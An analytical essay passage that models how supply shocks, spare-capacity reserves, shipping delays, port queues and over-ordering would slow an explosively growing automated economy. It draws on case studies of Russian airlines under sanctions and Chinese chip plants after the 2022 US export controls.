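The economy's doubling time rises from about 1.2 years to 1.3. After ten years, the economy would be about 190 times its original size instead of 400 times. But growth would remain explosive unless stoppages took up more than half the time.

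An economy that consumed much of its output would have a smaller margin above the threshold for explosive growth. If it grew at a continuous rate of 0.3, the same stoppages would reduce its average growth to 0.26, almost exactly at that threshold.

These shocks are severe by historical standards. An economy growing at a rate of 0.6 that stops growing for three months ends up 14% smaller than it would have been. That loss is about thirty times the estimated loss from Japan's earthquake and worse than the most pessimistic forecasts for Germany. The example assumes a shock of this size every two years. Shocks like those of recent decades would reduce average growth very little.

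The estimate is too low, however, if shocks destroy capital as well as delay new investment. If each shock destroyed a tenth of all machines, average growth would fall to 0.47 per year and the economy would double every year and a half. A war could destroy that much, but no recent natural disaster has come close in a large country.

Shocks might also become more frequent as growth speeds up, because new suppliers and untested equipment cause many of them. Suppose the economy loses three months to shocks for every doubling, however fast it grows. An economy that would otherwise double in 14 months takes 17, and one that would otherwise double in six months takes nine, which cuts its growth rate by a third. If failures come from building new things, making machines more productive speeds up growth less, much as it does when construction is slow.

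Replacing a sole supplier could take far longer than three months, because competitors would have to learn how to make its product. If growth stopped for two years out of every ten, the average rate would fall from 0.6 to 0.48. The effect also depends on what the supplier makes. When an electricity or gas supplier fails, its customers stop producing at once. But if ASML could no longer ship lithography machines, existing chip factories would keep working as long as they could get parts and repairs, and only the expansion of chip production would stop.

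### What it costs to keep spares

In February 1997 a fire destroyed a factory that made an essential brake part for Toyota, which had to halt production. Other suppliers improvised ways to make the part, and most of Toyota's assembly lines were running again within about a week. Few manufacturers have so many capable suppliers willing to drop other work, so most would need to arrange a second source in advance.

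Bahal, Jenkins and Lenzo (2025), in *Multisourcing and Supply Chain Disruptions*, estimate how much it helps to buy similar products from several suppliers. They studied 52 natural disasters in the United States between 1978 and 2017 and found that customers who did this lost 55–70% less sales growth when a disaster hit one of their suppliers. These customers depended less on any one supplier and bought more from the others. In a model of the whole economy, spreading all purchases this way reduces the loss of output by up to 90%. The real benefit would be smaller where a product has only one maker. Part of the difference might also arise because firms with several suppliers are better run in other ways, although Bahal and colleagues checked for several such differences, including bargaining power.

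The study does not measure what extra suppliers cost, but the growth formula gives a rough estimate. Suppose an economy produces new capital equal to 70% of its working capital each year and loses 10% of all its capital to upkeep, so it grows 60% a year. The table shows how growth changes if it also keeps idle capital in reserve.

| Idle capital, as a share of working capital | Growth rate | Growth given up |
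|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | – |
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.01 |
| 5% | 0.57 | 0.03 |
| 10% | 0.54 | 0.06 |
| 20% | 0.48 | 0.12 |

The stoppages in the earlier example lowered growth by 0.075. A 10% reserve in every industry would therefore be worthwhile only if it prevented most of them, and a 20% reserve would lower growth more than the stoppages do. Protecting only the inputs that are hardest to replace would lower growth much less. If these inputs account for 5% of working capital, even duplicating every plant that makes them would lower growth by 0.03.

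For things that keep well, stockpiles are even cheaper. If these critical inputs are worth 5% of a year's output, a three-month supply ties up about 1% of the economy's capital. The stockpiles would have to double every year along with the rest of the economy, and they would not help with a shortage of electricity or skilled repair. Chips could also become outdated in storage.

Private owners might keep too few spares even when spares are cheap for the economy as a whole. Idle equipment is much more expensive to its owner when the same money could earn 60% a year, and a competitor without reserves would grow faster until something went wrong. Most of the benefit of keeping spares would also go to firms further along the supply chain. Governments could require reserves, as the European Union did in 2022 when it told member countries to fill their gas storage to at least 80% by November.

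## Freight, spare parts and repair services

A stockpile of spare parts protects a factory only if someone can deliver the parts and fit them. Most economies rely on ships, trucks and travelling technicians for this, and any of them can arrive late or not at all. Delays lose more output when growth is fast, because a machine produces nothing while it is being shipped.

### Goods in transit as idle capital

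The value of goods on the way to a buyer is

goods in transit = daily deliveries × days in transit

A factory that receives $1 million of machines a day from sixty days away always has $60 million of machines on the road or at sea. If the journey lengthens to ninety days, another $30 million is tied up without adding anything to output. The factory's owner could have invested that money elsewhere, so the effective cost of a machine on arrival is

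price × e^(growth rate × journey time in years)

The table shows how much this adds to the price at different continuous growth rates.

| Journey | Growth of 0.03 a year | Growth of 0.3 | Growth of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.7% |
| 30 days | 0.2% | 2.5% | 5% |
| 60 days | 0.5% | 5% | 10% |

If every capital good spent two months in transit, the economy in the earlier example of idle reserves would grow at a rate of about 0.54 a year instead of 0.6, and its doubling time would rise from 14 months to 15. This overstates the usual effect of distance, because a container ship takes two to three weeks to cross from Shanghai to Los Angeles, and most buildings and power lines are made largely of materials from nearby. If only a quarter of capital goods travelled for two months, the growth rate would be about 0.58.

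Fast growth would also make air freight worthwhile for many more products. If flying goods costs $5 a kilogram more than sending them by sea and saves 30 days, then at 3% growth it pays only for goods worth more than about $2,000 a kilogram, such as chips. At 60% growth, it would pay for goods worth more than about $100 a kilogram, including a lot of machinery. But aircraft carry less than 1% of world trade by weight, so most of that machinery would still have to go by sea.

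### Adding ships, ports and trucks

The world's merchant fleet grew by 3.5% in 2025 and by about 40% over the past decade, according to *A Growing, Aging Global Fleet Faces a New Era of Shipping Disruption* (Schuler, 2026). Shipyards delivered 7.7% more tonnage in 2025 than the year before, and the UN trade agency UNCTAD expects deliveries to rise another 14% in 2026. Shipyards would have to build roughly twenty times as much as they did in 2025 to double the fleet in a single year.

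Container ship capacity has grown faster, rising 42% in five and a half years to 34 million TEU (twenty-foot containers), according to The Maritime Executive's *Container Fleet Smashes 34M TEU Record as Fleet Growth Accelerates*. At that pace it would double in about 11 years.

Shipbuilding can grow much faster than the fleet. Chinese yards plan to deliver nearly twice as much in 2028 as in 2025, measured by the work each ship requires, according to The Maritime Executive's *BIMCO* (2026). That would be growth of about 25% a year, close to the explosive threshold. Some ships will probably be late, though, and part of the increase comes from reopening disused docks, which the yards can do only once.

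An automated economy might not need twice as many ships each time it doubled. Coal, oil and gas make up more than a third of seaborne cargo by weight, and a switch to solar or nuclear power would free many of the ships that carry them. Builders could also put new factories close to their suppliers. A shortage of ships is therefore more likely to delay a boom than to set its long-run speed.

Ports take longer to build than trucks or warehouses, especially on land already in use. Shanghai built the first stage of its automated Yangshan terminal between 2014 and 2017. Long Beach, California, took from 2011 to 2021 to combine two old terminals into one, partly because it kept handling cargo throughout. By contrast, North American truck makers more than doubled their output of heavy trucks in the two years after the 2009 recession. A large warehouse often takes less than a year to build, and American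 developers completed about twice as much warehouse space in 2023 as in 2019.

### How port queues build up and clear

Suppose a port can unload 100 ships a week and 95 arrive. If a storm closes it for a week, 95 ships are left waiting. Once it reopens, the port can clear only five a week from the backlog on top of the new arrivals, so the queue lasts 19 weeks. If only 80 ships arrived each week, the port would clear the backlog in four. Fast growth would soon use up that spare capacity. In an economy that doubled every year, arrivals would rise by 1.3% a week, and a port with 5% spare capacity would be full within a month unless it kept expanding.

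The ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach ran out of spare capacity in late 2020, when Americans stuck at home bought furniture and electronics instead of holidays and restaurant meals. In 2021 the two ports handled about 18% more containers than in 2019 and still fell behind. Warehouses filled up, so importers left containers at the terminals, which left less room to unload the next ship. The queue peaked at 109 container ships in January 2022 and lasted until November 2022. It cleared because Americans were buying fewer goods and importers had sent much of their cargo to other coasts, not because the ports had become faster.

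A new round of congestion began in 2026. Since late 2023, attacks on ships in the Red Sea had pushed most container traffic between Asia and Europe onto the longer route around Africa. War between the United States and Iran then nearly closed the Strait of Hormuz, the exit from the Persian Gulf, and an unusually bad typhoon season disrupted Chinese ports.

| Date | Container capacity held up at ports | Share of the fleet |
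|---|---|---|
| 2022 peak | 4.0 million TEU | 15.7% |
| August 2026 | 4.3 million TEU | 12.6% |
| October 2026 | – | About 12% |
| November 2026 | 3.6 million TEU | Over 10% |

The first two rows come from *Enorma köer till världens hamnar* (Jacobs, 2026), which cites the analysts Linerlytica. The October figure is from the freight broker C.H. Robinson and the November one from DHL, so small differences between the rows may not mean much. *Ports Delays and Congestion Absorb 5% of Industry’s TEU Capacity*, in The Maritime Executive, reports a lower estimate from Sea-Intelligence, a research firm that measures how late ships run. It puts the lost capacity at only 5%, compared with a normal 2.2% before the pandemic. On either measure, delays now take up far more shipping capacity than they used to.

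Delays also spread from one port to the next. Schuler (2026) explains in *Port Congestion Ties Up 12% of Global Global Container Shipping Capacity* that a late ship may skip a port to get back on schedule. Its containers then have to wait for another ship, and empty containers don't get back to the exporters who need them.

Container volumes nevertheless grew by 5.1% in the first four months of 2026 (MarineLink, *Markets*, 2026) and reached a record in July (Strong, *Global container volumes hit record high*, 2026). UNCTAD expects total seaborne trade, including oil, to stay flat in 2026 and grow by 3.2% in 2027 (Global Issues, *Maritime trade stagnates amid geopolitical uncertainty*, 2026). By October, Gulf oil exports had recovered to 26% below their pre-war level, although ship traffic through Hormuz was still about 65% down in November (Schuler, *Gulf Oil Exports Recover as Hormuz Shipping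 Struggles*, 2026). Exports of refined products were still only about half their pre-war level, and European diesel cost 77% more than before the war.

Shipping recovers slowly even where the danger has receded. Shipping lines had moved 63% of their capacity between East Asia and Europe back to the Suez Canal by mid-October, according to Ship &amp; Bunker's *Container Lines Shift 63% of Far East-Europe Capacity Back to Suez Canal*. Schuler (2026) reports in *Suez Canal Return Won't Resolve Global Shipping Congestion, DHL Warns* that DHL thinks the switch could take another six to twelve months. By then the disruption will have lasted more than three years, long enough for Binder's economy to double two or three times.

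Long shipping detours alone would not do much harm to an explosively growing AI-driven economy. Sailing around Africa adds about ten days, which raises the effective cost of goods on that route by 1.7% at a growth rate of 0.6 per year. Shortages of fuel or a particular part would be much worse, because the machines that need them would stop.

### How over-ordering enlarges a shortage

Buyers often respond to a shortage by ordering more than they need. Suppose customers need 100 pumps and the manufacturer can make 80, so it fills four-fifths of every order. If customers order 125 pumps hoping to get 100, the apparent shortage grows from 20 pumps to 45, although they still need only 100.

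Longer waits can inflate orders even when buyers order only what they need. A shop that sells ten pumps a week and waits four weeks for delivery needs 40 on order. If the wait rises to eight weeks, it needs 80, so it orders an extra 40 at once, which lengthens the queue further. When the wait shortens again, the shop can stop ordering for a month, and the manufacturer's sales collapse even though people are buying as many pumps as before.

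Duplicate ordering during shortages is an old problem in electronics. In 2001, the network equipment maker Cisco wrote off about $2.25 billion of inventory after customers cancelled duplicate orders they had placed during a shortage. Shipping lines may now be making a similar mistake by ordering too many ships. According to DHL, container ships on order amount to 47.8% of the active fleet. Many of them will arrive in 2027 and 2028, when ports may be less congested, and a full return to the Suez Canal would reduce demand for container ships by about 10%.

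Manufacturers would find it even harder to spot false demand in a very fast boom. At a growth rate of 0.6, a customer whose wait rises from six months to a year has good reason to make each order 35% larger, because the company will be bigger when the goods arrive. Cancellations would therefore probably be common during explosive growth. They would waste some capital, but customers who were really doubling every year would soon need the surplus.

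### Russian airlines without Airbus and Boeing

A delayed spare part can idle a machine worth thousands of times more than the part. As with transformers, longer waits for replacements leave more machines out of service at any given time. Russian airlines show the effects of losing official supplies entirely.

In March 2022 Airbus and Boeing stopped sending parts and technical advice to Russia because of sanctions over the invasion of Ukraine. Western-built jets carried most Russian passengers. Aviation experts told Reuters that airlines would probably start stripping some jets to repair others within a year, and by August 2022 Reuters had found Aeroflot already doing so. In its plan that summer, the Russian government assumed that stripping some aircraft for parts would keep the rest flying through 2025.

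The fleet has lasted at least that long. In June 2026, the newspaper Kommersant counted 130 of 673 aircraft out of service at 11 airlines that carry more than 90% of Russian passengers, according to HNonline.sk's *V Rusku je každé piate lietadlo uzemnené* (2026). About four-fifths of the fleet was still flying more than four years after official support ended. Russian airlines carried about 112 million passengers in 2024, roughly as many as in 2021.

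They managed this partly by finding other suppliers. Reuters traced at least $1.2 billion of aircraft parts that reached Russian airlines between May 2022 and June 2023, often through intermediaries in countries such as Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. Aeroflot also sent an Airbus to Iran for repair. Airlines are still stripping aircraft for parts, and Ukraine's military intelligence service says the practice is becoming more common, according to *Цивільна авіація РФ виживає завдяки "авіаканібалізму"* (Чиренко, 2026). The service has an interest in making this claim because Ukraine is at war with Russia, but the claim is consistent with the number of aircraft on the ground.

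The safety record is disputed. Novaya Gazeta Europe, an exiled Russian newspaper, counted 208 incidents involving passenger aircraft in 2024, up from 161 in 2023, but Russian officials deny that flying has become more dangerous. Counts based on news reports can rise just because journalists pay more attention. From March 2022 to mid-2025, no Russian airline had a fatal crash in a Western-built airliner. A Russian-built Superjet crashed in July 2024, killing its crew of three, after mechanics had installed sensors incorrectly. A Soviet-built An-24 crashed a year later, killing 48 people.

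Costs have clearly risen, though nobody has published reliable figures for repairs per flight. Intermediaries charge for the risk they take, and grounded aircraft earn nothing. In November 2026 the Russian government was planning a ticket fee to support the country's aircraft makers, according to Euronews' *Russia plans ticket fee to bankroll struggling aircraft industry* (2026).

Russia has had much less success expanding its fleet. In 2022 the government planned for Russian factories to deliver more than 1,000 aircraft by 2030, with an all-Russian version of the MC-21 airliner arriving from 2024. Russia was still waiting for the MC-21 in August 2026, when Roslyakov (2026), in *Russia Is Betting on the MC-21 to Reverse Its Aviation Decline*, warned that the aircraft would not solve the industry's problems on its own. By October Russia was asking Vietnam for planes, according to Euronews'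 *Russia asks Vietnam for planes as seized Western fleet falls apart* (2026).

Losing a supplier of new equipment would do far more harm to an automated economy's growth than losing repair support for old equipment. A fleet that lost 5% of its working aircraft every year would have 81% left after four years, about the share now flying in Russia. If an automated economy lost an extra 5% of its machines a year, its growth rate would fall from 0.60 to 0.55. If it could no longer get an essential kind of new machine, its expansion could stop.

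However, Russia's airlines faced easier conditions than a complete loss of support would create. They had spare aircraft because many foreign routes had closed, they owned dozens of nearly identical jets that they could take apart for parts, and they never lost access to parts completely. Some groundings were also unrelated to sanctions, since a manufacturing defect in Pratt & Whitney engines grounded hundreds of Airbus jets around the world. We also don't know how many of the 673 aircraft would normally be undergoing maintenance. The most useful data would be flying hours and part failures for each type of aircraft, compared with the same types elsewhere. Russia stopped publishing detailed figures for individual airlines in 2022.

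The evidence from military aviation is similar but even less transparent. *Wings Still Clipped* (Salisbury, 2025) finds that Russia has kept its air force flying despite the embargo, but has had persistent difficulty getting electronics and machine tools.

### Chinese chip factories after October 2022

American rules introduced on 7 October 2022 barred US citizens and residents from helping Chinese plants make advanced chips without a licence. Within a week, The Wall Street Journal reported that the American equipment makers KLA and Lam Research had withdrawn staff from Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), a flash-memory maker in Wuhan, and had stopped supporting machines already in the plant and installing new ones. ASML told its American employees to stop serving Chinese customers, but employees of other nationalities could continue much of the work. Plants that made older kinds of chip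 kept most of their support.

YMTC stayed in the market for advanced flash memory after the United States added it to a trade blacklist in December 2022, although the research firm TrendForce thought at the time that it might leave by 2024. In early 2025, the analysis firm TechInsights took apart one of YMTC's new memory chips and found 294 layers, close to the most advanced products of its foreign rivals. That September, YMTC set up a company to build a third plant in Wuhan.

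How YMTC recovered is only partly known. State investors put in about $7 billion, and the company bought more machines from Chinese suppliers. It probably also relied on stored parts and on its own engineers' experience with the foreign machines. Its new chips show that it can make an advanced product, but YMTC doesn't publish how often its machines break down or how many of its wafers are usable, so it is unclear how much of its old output it lost or what the recovery cost.

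China's largest contract chipmaker, SMIC, also kept advancing. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with an SMIC processor that American officials had not expected so soon. SMIC had bought much of the equipment it needed before the rules took effect. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that close to 40% of Huawei's newest AI chips worked, up from about 20% a year earlier. Poor servicing might explain some of the failures, but so might the difficulty of printing such fine patterns without EUV machines, which ASML has never been allowed to sell to China.

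These plants kept running for years after losing their American technicians, but installation of new equipment stopped within days. That is consistent with what happened in Russia, though neither China nor Russia lost all outside help. China was ASML's largest market in 2024, and some foreign technicians never left. It is still unclear how long an advanced chip plant could run without any outside parts or service.

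Monthly records of output, machine downtime and defects from before and after October 2022 would show how much the withdrawal hurt YMTC's production. Samsung's memory plant in Xi'an would be a good comparison, because it makes a similar product in the same country and the United States let it keep its American support.
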